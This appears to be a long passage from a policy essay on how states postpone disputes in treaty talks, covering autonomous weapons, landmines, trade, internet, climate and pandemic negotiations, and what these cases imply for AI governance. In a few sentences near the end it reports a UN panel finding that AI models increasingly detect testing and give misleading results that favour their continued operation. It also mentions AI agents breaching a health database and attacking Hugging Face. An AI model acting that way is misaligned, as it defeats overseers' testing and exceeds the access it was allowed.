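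Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement to extend talks a "significant achievement" because the path to a binding treaty was still open. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported that she wanted states to begin work the following Monday. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). An unnamed diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

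In October 2023, António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026, a goal the conference missed. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that in his video message to the conference, Guterres urged states to move towards negotiating one. The demand had softened along with the mandates, at least as its most senior supporter expressed it.

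Nakamitsu is right that the members have not ruled out a treaty, but they have postponed the dispute over binding rules. The experts work by consensus, so Russia can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as it blocked a negotiating mandate in 2026. The members also did not adopt a standstill, so every army remains free to develop and use these weapons in the meantime.

### What happened to the demand for rules

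Support for a treaty rose during the talks, when it should have fallen if talks used up the demand for one. At the first informal meeting in 2014, campaigners counted five states that wanted a ban. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group. By August 2026 more than 70 had done so, including 66 members of the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Halfway through the November conference, the coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). These counts measure slightly different things, since a state can want a binding instrument without liking the experts' draft.

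Votes in the General Assembly's disarmament committee have been steadier. By Stop Killer Robots' count, the yearly resolutions on autonomous weapons won 164 votes in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. No more than five states voted against in any of those years, though the United States, which had supported the first two resolutions, voted against the 2025 one. The total recovered to 163 in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

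The 2023 resolution stressed an urgent need to address the problem and asked the Secretary-General for a report. The Red Cross committee describes the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, so about the same number of governments now support a stronger request. But governments give up little by voting for a resolution in the Assembly, and some of the 163 may want a text that isn't binding.

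This growth is hard to credit to the talks, because the war in Ukraine has shown every government what drones can do. Still, the talks gave officials from countries without advanced weapons a reason to form a position and produced a draft those countries could support. The evidence does not support the simplest version of the worry, that governments lose interest in a rule once they have somewhere to discuss it.

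The governments whose consent matters most have changed their positions less. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed treaty talks in 2018 and binding rules in 2026, and India was also among the main opponents of negotiations, according to Lex International, a philanthropic group quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or would accept one, Antena 3 reported. In 2018, China had already called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would have qualified.

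Antena 3 also lists European and NATO states as open to a protocol, but says Britain, France and Germany were among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. A protocol would bind its members, so the three governments may have preferred a non-binding text without being ready to block a binding one.

Autonomous weapons have changed more than most of these positions have. In 2014, those in service were mainly guns and missiles that shot down incoming fire, along with a few munitions that homed in on radar. In 2021, a UN panel reported that drones able to attack without an operator had been used in Libya, though it did not establish that any of them had killed someone that way. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that drones capable of striking independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread. Anews cautions that public information often does not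 show how much a person was involved in a given attack. In Ukraine, operators increasingly assign tasks to groups of drones instead of piloting each one, according to RBC-Ukraine, though manufacturers expect people to keep deciding when to strike.

As the talks went on, supporters of a treaty may also have lost their readiness to leave. After the 2021 conference failed, Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots expected states such as New Zealand or Austria to begin negotiations outside the UN, as Farge reported for Reuters. Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded that the Geneva talks were making no progress and recommended an alternative process that would decide by majority vote, but nobody started one. The 2023 mandate gave supporters three years of drafting to take part in, and the 42 states that were ready to negotiate in 2025 wanted to do so "within the CCW" (the convention).

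Other explanations are possible. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made many European governments reluctant to give up any weapon, whether or not talks continued in Geneva. Supporters may also have thought that a treaty without Russia and the United States was not worth having. But two earlier groups of states, negotiating under the same convention against much the same opponents, left the talks.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

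Antipersonnel mines kill and maim people long after a war ends, and by the mid-1990s campaigners wanted to abolish them. In May 1996 the convention's members amended their protocol on mines. The new rules required mines to be detectable and many of them to self-destruct after a set time. But armies could still lay them, and governments could put off some of the requirements for nine years.

The weak result gave supporters of a ban a reason to pursue it elsewhere. In October 1996 Canada hosted about 50 of them in Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the meeting by inviting everyone back the following year to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria had a draft ready, and states negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States withdrew from the talks after failing to get an exception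 for Korea and a delay before the ban took effect. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

Talks on cluster munitions followed the same path. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and some lie unexploded until someone touches them. In November 2006 the convention's members refused to start negotiating a ban and offered more expert discussions instead. Norway announced its own process, and in Oslo in February 2007, 46 states committed to finishing a treaty by the end of 2008. These and other states adopted one in Dublin in May 2008, 15 months later. In November, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told The Guardian that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, and she rejected the American request for five years.

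Further talks do not always weaken the pressure for a treaty. Norway pursued one in 2006 despite an offer of more talks. This took a government willing to host treaty negotiations, pay for much of the work and accept a quarrel with its allies. Canada and Norway are both NATO members, and the United States disliked both treaties.

The weapons also suited this approach. Mines were cheap and old, and some retired generals thought they had little military value. A ban on a physical object is easy to understand, and a government can show it has complied by blowing up its stockpile in front of witnesses. Many of the negotiating states had mines or unexploded bombs in their fields, so they knew the harm at first hand.

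Voting made the texts stronger. The Ottawa treaty was negotiated under a two-thirds rule, so the other governments could reject the exceptions the United States wanted. Under a consensus rule, those exceptions would probably have ended up in the treaty, or there would have been no treaty.

The drawback was that major military powers, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, joined neither treaty. Supporters hoped that the bans would stigmatize the weapons even among countries that did not join, and to some extent they did. Members of the Ottawa treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost disappeared. But countries that had not joined could still use the weapons when they wanted them badly enough. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in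 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024.

### Why five countries left the Ottawa treaty

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which was never bound by the ban, and they argued that they could not give up a weapon their likely attacker was using. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so.

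Ukraine, also a member of the Ottawa treaty, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty does not provide for suspension. A state can withdraw with six months' notice, but the withdrawal does not take effect while that state is at war.

These departures weaken the argument that states can make a treaty first and bring in the great powers later. Russia had still not joined nearly three decades after the signing in Ottawa, and its neighbours decided that the ban's drawbacks were too great. In the terms used for the other disputes, the ban settled the question for countries that expected no invasion but only managed it for those on Russia's border, where the restraint eventually failed.

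The treaty has survived, though, with about 160 states still in it, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The five that left did so openly, through their parliaments, instead of laying mines in secret. This suggests that they considered the ban a real constraint, since states rarely withdraw from an agreement that requires nothing of them.

### Whether states could leave again over AI

States can legally take this route for autonomous weapons, and part of the preparation is done. The experts have written a draft that another conference could use. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, four of the seven states behind the November proposal, belonged to the small group that organised the cluster munitions talks with Norway. Under the Oslo voting rule, a two-thirds majority of the convention's 128 members would be 86. The 98 supporters counted in November might therefore have won, unless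 more than a dozen were outside the convention.

When consensus fails, states can also take a treaty to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Reuters reported after the conference that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process for autonomous weapons outside the consensus forum.

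The military case for leaving the talks to negotiate a separate treaty is weaker than it was for mines. Armies regard autonomy as a technology of the future, and Ukraine values it for its defence. An inspector who opens a drone may not be able to tell whether its software waits for a person's approval, and an update could quickly change whether it does. The likely sponsors do not build most of these weapons, so a treaty among them would give up little. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty has the same problem, since it won 122 votes at the UN but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

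The consensus forum has had one success with a future weapon. ICRC (2026), a paper urging states to negotiate, notes that the convention banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. The ban came in 1995, just after the United States had given up its own plans for such weapons. The Guardian's claim that the convention has produced no new law on weapons in thirty years is slightly too harsh, because members adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. But they have not agreed to restrict another type of weapon since they amended the mine rules in 1996.

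An exit would achieve less for the most advanced civilian AI models than it did for mines. Dozens of states that joined the Ottawa treaty had mines in their stockpiles, so they could remove many of them without help from the United States or Russia. A group without the United States and China would have few of the leading AI models to restrict at home, so it would depend mostly on controlling access to its markets.

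When states leave a forum to negotiate elsewhere, their departure can also change what happens in the original forum. The convention's members told their experts to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions a year after refusing to negotiate on them and nine months after Norway's process began. The United States and other major producers then supported a draft that would have banned only older cluster munitions. At the 2011 review conference, about 50 states, most of them members of the stronger treaty, refused to accept the draft because it would have legally permitted weapons they had banned.

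## How postponed disputes come back

The dispute over autonomous weapons has returned to the same forum every few years under a new mandate. Other disputes have come back in less predictable ways. Governments have defined a treaty's vague terms in national law, refused to renew a temporary promise, moved an argument to another organisation, returned with a larger demand, or delayed a whole treaty because of the part it left open. The five cases below show how this happens and what the consequences are. They don't show how often postponed disputes come back, because all five did.

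### National law: what counts as abusing a patent

The WTO's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, which took effect in 1995, obliges members to grant patents for at least twenty years, including on medicines. The United States wanted strong protection for its drug companies, while many developing countries wanted to keep making or buying cheap copies. Negotiators reached agreement by using deliberately vague terms. Members may take "appropriate measures" to prevent the "abuse" of patents, and may allow exceptions that do not "unreasonably conflict" with a patent's normal use, but the agreement defines none of these terms.

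Brazil and Argentina soon defined them in their own laws. In 1996 both changed their rules on compulsory licences, under which a government lets another manufacturer use a patent without its owner's consent. Argentina treated anti-competitive practices as abuse. Brazil included failure to use a patent, which could mean importing a drug instead of making it in Brazil. The United States filed WTO complaints against both countries in 2000 and settled both before any ruling. Brazil kept its law and promised to consult the US government before using it against an American patent holder.

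Both sides had reason to fear a ruling because it would have given the vague words a single meaning. In November 2001 WTO members declared that each of them had "the freedom to determine the grounds" for compulsory licences. This let each member decide what counts as abuse without requiring them to agree on a definition.

A statistical study of patent laws from 2000 to 2012 examined why some governments used this freedom sooner than others. The researchers recorded when each country's law first allowed compulsory licences on three grounds: the public interest, unused patents, and patents that depend on one another, which is common in HIV treatments that combine several drugs. They then estimated how quickly different kinds of countries passed such laws.

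Democracies in which few patients could get HIV drugs added the public interest to their laws sooner than other countries. In the study's worked example, their rate was a modest 17% or so higher than that of non-democracies. Countries with fewer patented HIV drugs on their markets acted sooner on unused patents, and those where a few companies owned most of the patents acted sooner on dependent ones. This suggests that governments interpret vague terms according to what their own voters need. But TRIPS gave developing countries until 2000 to comply, and some of them much longer, so the dates of their laws partly reflect the treaty's deadlines. The result on dependent patents comes from a small group of mostly industrialised countries.

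The dispute over abuse counts as displaced because it moved from the treaty into dozens of national laws. Using those laws was slow and risky. Brazil spent years threatening to license HIV drugs to bargain down their prices, and issued its first such licence only in 2007.

The United States partly changed its position. It stopped challenging licences for HIV drugs at the WTO, and in 2021 the Biden administration supported suspending patent protection for COVID-19 vaccines. In June 2022 WTO members agreed on a narrower exception for the vaccines and gave themselves six months to decide about tests and treatments, but they still had not agreed by early 2024.

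### A renewal date: customs duties on downloads

Countries can charge customs duty on a film imported on disc, but in 1998 WTO members promised not to charge it on electronic transmissions, such as a film download, until their next ministerial conference. They have disagreed ever since about whether to make this moratorium permanent. The United States and the European Union argue that a permanent ban would make digital trade more predictable. Many developing countries worry about lost revenue. Estimates from 2024 put their losses at about $10 billion a year, including more than $500 million for India, according to Outlook Business' *Streaming Netflix, Downloading Games May Get Costlier*.

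Members kept renewing the moratorium, apart from a lapse between 1999 and 2001. It preserved the status quo and kept the dispute under control, because governments that wanted the tariff revenue did not collect it. Even Indonesia, which added digital goods to its tariff schedule in 2018, set the rate at zero.

The WTO moratorium expired on 30 March 2026 after talks in Yaoundé, Cameroon, failed to extend it. The United States wanted to make it permanent, and Brazil wanted two more years. Diplomats drafted a compromise of four years plus a one-year buffer, and Brazil countered with four years and a review halfway through, according to CNA's *WTO talks end in deadlock after Brazil blocks deal over e-commerce duties*. The two sides then differed by little more than a review clause and an extra year, but they could not agree. Members are now free to charge duties on downloads.

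Accounts of Brazil's reasons differ. A Brazilian diplomat told Reuters that nobody could predict what e-commerce would look like in four or five years, which is an argument about the rule itself. But AFP's sources said Brazil blocked the text to protest the lack of progress in separate agriculture talks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals* (2026). If they are right, Brazil used the renewal date to press an unrelated demand.

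Any promise that needs everyone's consent every two years can fail at each renewal. If one renewal in twenty fails, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 60%.

The deadlock also prevented a minimal deal on WTO reform, which members had seemed close to reaching a day earlier. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, announced that the United States would now work outside the organisation "with all interested partners", according to Malay Mail's *US trade chief slams WTO after failure to extend e‑commerce moratorium* (2026).

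A group of WTO members has negotiated an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that permanently bans customs duties on digital trade among its participants, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). By July the group had 67 participants, about 40% of the WTO's membership. They cannot add the agreement to WTO rules without consensus, so they announced interim arrangements that rely on the WTO's director-general and staff.

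India and Pakistan asked what authority those arrangements had. The United States and Brazil, which had been on opposite sides in Yaoundé, joined in the questioning, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The United States wants a permanent ban on duties as much as the 67 do, but it insisted that their deal was "not a WTO agreement".

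Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that in October the WTO's General Council again took no decision on the moratorium. Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) found no real progress in any of the main negotiations that autumn and attributed this to governments' preoccupation with wars, energy prices and tariffs. At the end of November the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called progress too slow and urged members to prepare for the next ministerial conference, in 2028 (WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026)). Other concerns have therefore pushed aside a dispute that members had been managing, even though the American and Brazilian positions were closer in Yaoundé than they had been before.

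Members learned surprisingly little about their disagreement from 28 years of temporary promises not to charge duties on downloads. Koremenos's case for temporary agreements depends on states learning from experience who gains. But as long as nobody charged the duties, members could not observe how much money the duties would raise or how much trade they would discourage.

### Another forum: who governs the internet

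In 2005 governments met in Tunis for a UN summit on the information society. The US government supervised ICANN, the Californian non-profit that managed the system of internet domain names, such as .org. China, Brazil, Iran and others wanted governments to share that supervision, but the US refused to give it up.

The summit responded with "enhanced cooperation", which would let governments act "on an equal footing" in internet policy but not in day-to-day technical matters. Some governments took this to mean a new intergovernmental body. The United States and its allies thought existing organisations could achieve it by working together better. The summit also asked the UN to set up the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss policy but cannot make binding decisions.

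Supporters of a new body did not get one, though India proposed a UN committee of 50 states in 2011. In December 2012 the argument continued in Dubai, where members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, were revising a 1988 treaty on international telephone and data traffic. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the treaty to cover parts of internet policy.

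The ITU's head had promised that the Dubai conference would work by consensus. But late one night the chairman asked delegates to show whether they supported a resolution on the internet, then treated it as adopted. The resolution repeated a line from Tunis about the "equal role" of all governments in internet governance. The next day delegates voted 77 to 33 for a disputed phrase on states' access to telecommunications. Eighty-nine states signed the new treaty, and 55 did not, including the United States and most of Europe.

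When states reopened the issue in Dubai, they split over a treaty on another subject. The treaty's 1988 rules had applied to almost every country, but since 2015 some states have followed the new version and others the old one. Expert groups at the ITU have failed to agree on whether to revise the rules again. Two UN working groups on enhanced cooperation also ended without agreed recommendations, in 2014 and 2018.

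Some governments did change their positions. In 2014, a year after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, the US government announced plans to end its supervision of ICANN, and it did so in October 2016. India began to support a system in which companies and civil society also take part. These changes removed the main grievance of 2005, although ICANN is still subject to Californian law. They resulted more from Snowden's disclosures and from politics in Washington and New Delhi than from anything negotiators had agreed in Tunis.

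When the UN General Assembly reviewed the Tunis results in December 2025, it made the Internet Governance Forum permanent but did not create an intergovernmental body for internet policy. The dispute moved elsewhere in 2012 and has remained unsettled since. The forum, which began as a trial, still has no power to negotiate after twenty years.

### A larger demand: paying for climate damage

Negotiators use the term "loss and damage" for climate harm that measures such as sea walls and hardier crops cannot prevent, such as the loss of an island to the sea. This issue has been even more awkward for rich countries than the dispute over who must cut emissions, because it raises the question of whether polluters owe their victims money.

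| Talks | What vulnerable countries wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| 1991, before the climate convention | An insurance pool for losses from rising seas, paid for by industrialised countries | A mention of insurance in the convention |
| Warsaw, 2013 | A mechanism that could provide money | A mechanism to share knowledge and improve coordination and support |
| Paris, 2015 | A permanent place in the treaty | An article of its own, with a decision that it is no basis for "liability or compensation" |
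| Glasgow, 2021 | A finance facility | The Glasgow Dialogue, to discuss funding until 2024 |
| Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | A dedicated fund | A fund, with details to follow |

The demand grew from insurance against rising seas to money for storms, floods and droughts across the developing world. Each softer result kept the subject on the agenda, which supports the view that weak bodies can be useful later. But the Glasgow Dialogue, a series of discussions planned to last three years, had met only once when governments agreed to the fund.

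Events outside the talks probably mattered more. In the summer of 2022, floods in Pakistan, which was then chairing the Group of 77, caused about $30 billion in damage and economic losses. The developing countries stayed united in Sharm el-Sheikh. Negotiators took almost two days to agree to put funding on the agenda, on the understanding that liability was excluded. Towards the end, the EU offered to support a fund for particularly vulnerable countries, and the United States dropped its opposition.

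Governments agreed on the fund's rules in 2023 and kept contributions voluntary. By late 2025 they had pledged roughly $800 million and paid in about half. The fund invited its first applications that November and offered $250 million.

The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated in 2018 that climate damage beyond what adaptation could prevent would cost developing countries $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. The lower figure is nearly $800 million a day, so everything governments had pledged would cover about one day of damage. Such estimates vary widely with assumptions about warming and adaptation, but even if the damage were much lower, the pledges would leave most of it uncovered.

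Most governments now accept that a fund should exist, but the dispute over who owes what remains unresolved because nobody is obliged to contribute. The United States left the fund's board in March 2025. The United Arab Emirates pledged $100 million, although the 1992 convention does not list it as an industrialised country. That pledge slightly weakened the old division between donors and recipients, but China has accepted no duty to pay.

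The dispute over compensation has also moved to the courts. Vanuatu, which had proposed the insurance pool in 1991, led a campaign to ask the International Court of Justice about states' climate duties. In July 2025 the court advised that states breaching these duties may owe compensation to the states they harm, if the harmed states can show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage. The opinion is not binding, but it gives vulnerable countries a legal argument that rich countries had tried to exclude in Paris.

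### A block on the treaty: sharing pathogens and vaccines

In May 2025, after more than three years of talks, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement but left its hardest part to an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and companies that use them would share vaccines, tests and treatments or contribute money. The agreement puts access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing" but leaves most of the terms open.

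Governments had this argument before, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO laboratories around the start of 2007. Indonesia complained that companies used such samples to make vaccines its people could not afford. WHO members resolved the matter for influenza in 2011 with a system that included standard contracts. Developing countries now want similar contracts for other pathogens.

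The Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 states ratify it. Until then, even provisions that hardly anyone disputes have no legal force.

Members missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. They extended the talks until the next Assembly, in May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). Developing countries also secured a firmer mandate, which requires negotiators to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". Japan, Switzerland and the EU had tried to keep this clause out. Pakistan had wanted negotiators to "finalize" the contracts, and Colombia reportedly wanted members to consider voting if they could not reach consensus (Ramakrishnan, *WHO*, 2026, a report for the Third World Network, which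 advocates for developing countries).

In July the Africa Group and the EU each presented a model of the system.

| Question | Africa Group's federated model | EU's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and data? | The country or region that provides them | Existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| What must a manufacturer sign? | A data agreement with the provider and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access | Binding terms that vary with the type of access |
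| What does the model favour? | State control and early obligations | Flexibility and broad participation |

Suppose a laboratory in Nigeria sequences a new virus. Under the African model, a vaccine company would have to accept both contracts before using the data. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that requiring full contracts from the earliest stages of research would slow scientists, burden small companies and drive users to other sources (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). Developing countries fear that an open route would let companies take the sequence and owe nothing. Pakistan told the Assembly that hybrid proposals would protect "the commercial privileges of a handful of manufacturers" (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHA79*).

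Some of the argument is about whether to defer again. Under one option, the annex would contain only minimum requirements, and WHO would negotiate contracts with manufacturers later. More than 80 states have instead proposed standard contracts that users would accept at the start. The Africa Group said that delaying contracts until companies had made and patented their products was "procrastination". Namibia objected to leaving the contracts to a future meeting of the treaty's parties. It also warned against writing access duties with "shall" while writing benefit-sharing duties with "options" and "where available".

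When negotiators met again on 2 November, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told them that they did not need a perfect system and could strengthen it as they learned from experience, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. After the previous session, a few delegations had told Ramakrishnan there was no reason to rush, given what was at stake.

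The November session ended after two weeks with "significant progress" but no agreement. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported that members planned three more sessions for January, February and March. That schedule effectively rules out a special session in 2026. However, members reaffirmed the May 2027 deadline, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

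Governments have so far postponed the dispute over pathogens, but their positions have moved. Both models include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, identifiers that trace a sample and its data, and binding contracts. Governments have found more common ground on this issue in eighteen months than on enhanced cooperation in twenty years. One likely reason is that neither side can have the Pandemic Agreement without the annex, whereas opponents of a new internet body lost nothing by waiting. The influenza system also gave negotiators a working example.

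The United States has left WHO, so it doesn't face the same pressure. It has sought pathogen samples and data through bilateral health deals with African governments. If enough countries accept such deals, part of this dispute will move into bilateral negotiations before WHO members adopt the annex.

### Which AI disputes are on the same routes

The Council of Europe's AI convention resembles TRIPS even in its wording, since it lets each party choose "other appropriate measures" for private companies. If the patent study is a guide, democracies under public pressure will define them first. But a WTO member that interpreted TRIPS too freely risked a complaint and trade sanctions, which gave both sides a reason to bargain. Parties to the AI convention face no such penalty, so they have less reason to bring their readings closer together. (American chip rules are also national law, but as unilateral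 action they do not interpret any shared text.)

None of the AI agreements described so far contains a rule that, like the moratorium, expires unless members renew it. The closest parallel is the US-China tariff truce, which expires in January. When the two governments negotiate an extension, either could make it conditional on concessions on chips, which the truce does not cover, much as Brazil reportedly tied the moratorium's extension to agriculture in Yaoundé.

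The dispute over global rules for AI most closely resembles the one over the internet. Both began with many governments asking for a larger role and the United States refusing, and both produced a yearly forum that can discuss but not negotiate. Governments have also started to take AI to other forums, such as China's new organisation in Shanghai. As with the internet in Dubai, governments frustrated with the UN dialogue could try to put AI rules into a treaty on something else and split that treaty's members. China's situation has changed since 2005, however, because it now has leading AI companies that a strong intergovernmental body might constrain.

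The dispute over access to compute resembles the early climate dispute over loss and damage, with similar arguments about voluntary payments and China's role. But the demand has not grown yet, and if anything it has shrunk from a fund to a list of financing options. A claim for compensation would be a larger demand, and so far Australia has not made one against the United States over the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's health database.

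No AI treaty is being held up by a missing annex. The US-China incident channel still has no published reporting threshold, but the two governments could use it without one.

Negotiators of a future AI treaty might leave risk thresholds to an annex or protocol, and would then have to decide whether the treaty could take effect before the thresholds were agreed. If it could, as with the climate convention, states that dislike thresholds could join and keep postponing them. Making the treaty wait, as with the Pandemic Agreement, would give both sides a reason to finish the thresholds, but it would also delay any incident reporting or testing they had already agreed on.

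## Whether delay helps or hurts when the technology moves fast

WHO members can spend another year on the Pandemic Agreement's annex without the subject changing much. Governments discussing AI have less time, because companies may replace the systems under discussion before the next meeting. Delay can still help if, in the meantime, evidence improves, verification gets easier or an incident alarms everyone. But it can also strengthen one side's bargaining position, or let a technology develop until nobody can verify compliance with a ban on it.

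### What governments could learn by waiting

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but it might be too late to act by the time they have it. David Collingridge described the same problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, changing the technology is slow and expensive.

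The panel's mandate does not allow it to tell governments what to do about this, but António Guterres told them "do not wait" at the report's launch in July, according to UN News (2026). A government that prefers to wait can point out that the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The best historical argument for patience comes from arms verification. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to admit arms inspectors because it expected them to spy. "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese", Nikita Khrushchev told an American envoy, as the political scientist James Fearon recounts (*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, 1998). Satellites later let each superpower count the other's missile launchers, so by 1972 they could agree on limits without inspectors. The two governments also spent six years arguing over inspections for a complete ban on nuclear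 tests. In 1963 they settled for a ban that left out underground tests, because each side could detect the other kinds of test from a distance.

With AI, verification may be getting harder. The panel reports that leading models are becoming better at recognising when someone is testing them and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. If this continues, governments could learn less from a safety test in 2028 than from the same test in 2026. Researchers may find better methods, but the panel considers the current ones underdeveloped.

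### Did the Hugging Face attack change any government's mind?

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave governments a common example of what could go wrong. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate that September mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Much of that increase probably had other causes, since AI had also become far more widely used.

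Official positions changed much less. The United States rejected global governance of AI both before and after the attack. France's Security Council briefing and the Finnish-Norwegian call for mandatory testing were new, but Canada, Germany and Australia, which endorsed the call, had already signed the Seoul statement on risk thresholds.

The attack's most likely real effect is the US-China incident channel, which the two governments agreed on about two months later. But they had already decided to hold an AI dialogue in May, so the attack may only have given them a more urgent subject. It might also have influenced Donald Trump's "joint guardrails". No government appears to have dropped an objection to binding rules because of the attack.

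The Chernobyl disaster had a clearer effect. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the explosion, states adopted a convention that requires a government to report any nuclear accident that could affect another country. Negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines for such reports, which the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. States did not adopt a treaty on operating reactors safely until 1994, and it relies on governments reviewing one another's reports.

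The accident therefore led to a duty to warn much sooner than it led to safety rules, and the AI talks have also started with a warning channel. If experts listed reportable AI events now, governments could adopt the list quickly after the next serious incident, though they would also have to agree on what had happened. The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak led to much less progress on verification, partly because Moscow denied its cause for thirteen years.

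### A larger share of a smaller total

Delay can also change how countries divide the benefits of cooperation. Suppose countries A and B could cooperate on AI for 13 years, together gaining 10 units a year, and A expects to become stronger. If they settle now, A can get 60% of the benefit, but in three years it could get 80%.

| Choice | A's total | B's total | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle now at 60:40 | 78 | 52 | 130 |
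| Wait three years, then settle at 80:20 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Settle now at 70:30 | 91 | 39 | 130 |

Waiting would waste 30 of the 130 available now, leaving 80 for A and 20 for B. A still prefers waiting to an immediate 60:40 split, which would give it only 78. However, any immediate deal that gives A between 80 and 110 would suit both countries. A 70:30 split, for example, would give A 91 and B 39. If both countries understand this, they have no reason to wait, but two problems could still prevent a deal.

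A and B may disagree about the future. Suppose B thinks it will be the stronger side in three years and could then get 60%, so it expects 60 from waiting, while A expects 80. Together they want at least 140, more than the 130 available, so no split satisfies both.

A and B may also be unable to make the split last. Suppose they settle at 70:30, but after three years A uses its new strength to demand 80% from then on. B ends up with 29 instead of 39. That is still more than the 20 it would get by waiting, so B would sign if it had no other choice. But if B could get 35 by cutting off A's supplies now to slow its rise, it would do that instead. A would gladly promise to keep the 70:30 split, but nobody could enforce the promise.

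Both problems come from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a paper on why states fight when a peaceful deal would leave both sides better off. In 1904 Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it was almost certain it would win a war. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by revealing its plans, because Russia could have used them to prepare. Fearon also points out that a declining state may attack a rising one because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

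In his 1998 article Fearon applied similar reasoning to treaties. States bargain harder over an agreement they expect to last, because a bad share would hurt them for longer. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, argued for holding out in the arms race because the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He was right in the end, but the Soviet Union lasted another 36 years and caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons before it collapsed.

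The United States and China may both expect to do better later. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The United States could reasonably expect its chip controls to preserve that lead, while China could expect its own chipmakers to catch up. Neither can easily show the other what its unreleased models can do. The controls also resemble B's decision to cut off A's supplies.

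The example assumes that both countries want a deal and disagree only about how to divide the gains. If Washington thinks a global rule is worth nothing, there are no gains to divide. But Fearon warns that a government that seems uninterested in a deal may be holding out for a better one.

A deadline can end such a standoff if missing it has real consequences. Fearon found that the deadlines negotiators set for themselves in world trade talks were largely useless. But the main concessions in the Kennedy Round came in 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate expired. The Seoul ministers faced no consequences for missing their own deadline on risk thresholds.

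### The warheads that SALT I left out

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers each had for five years while they negotiated a fuller treaty. It did not limit MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and can send each to a different target, so either government could multiply its warheads without adding missiles.

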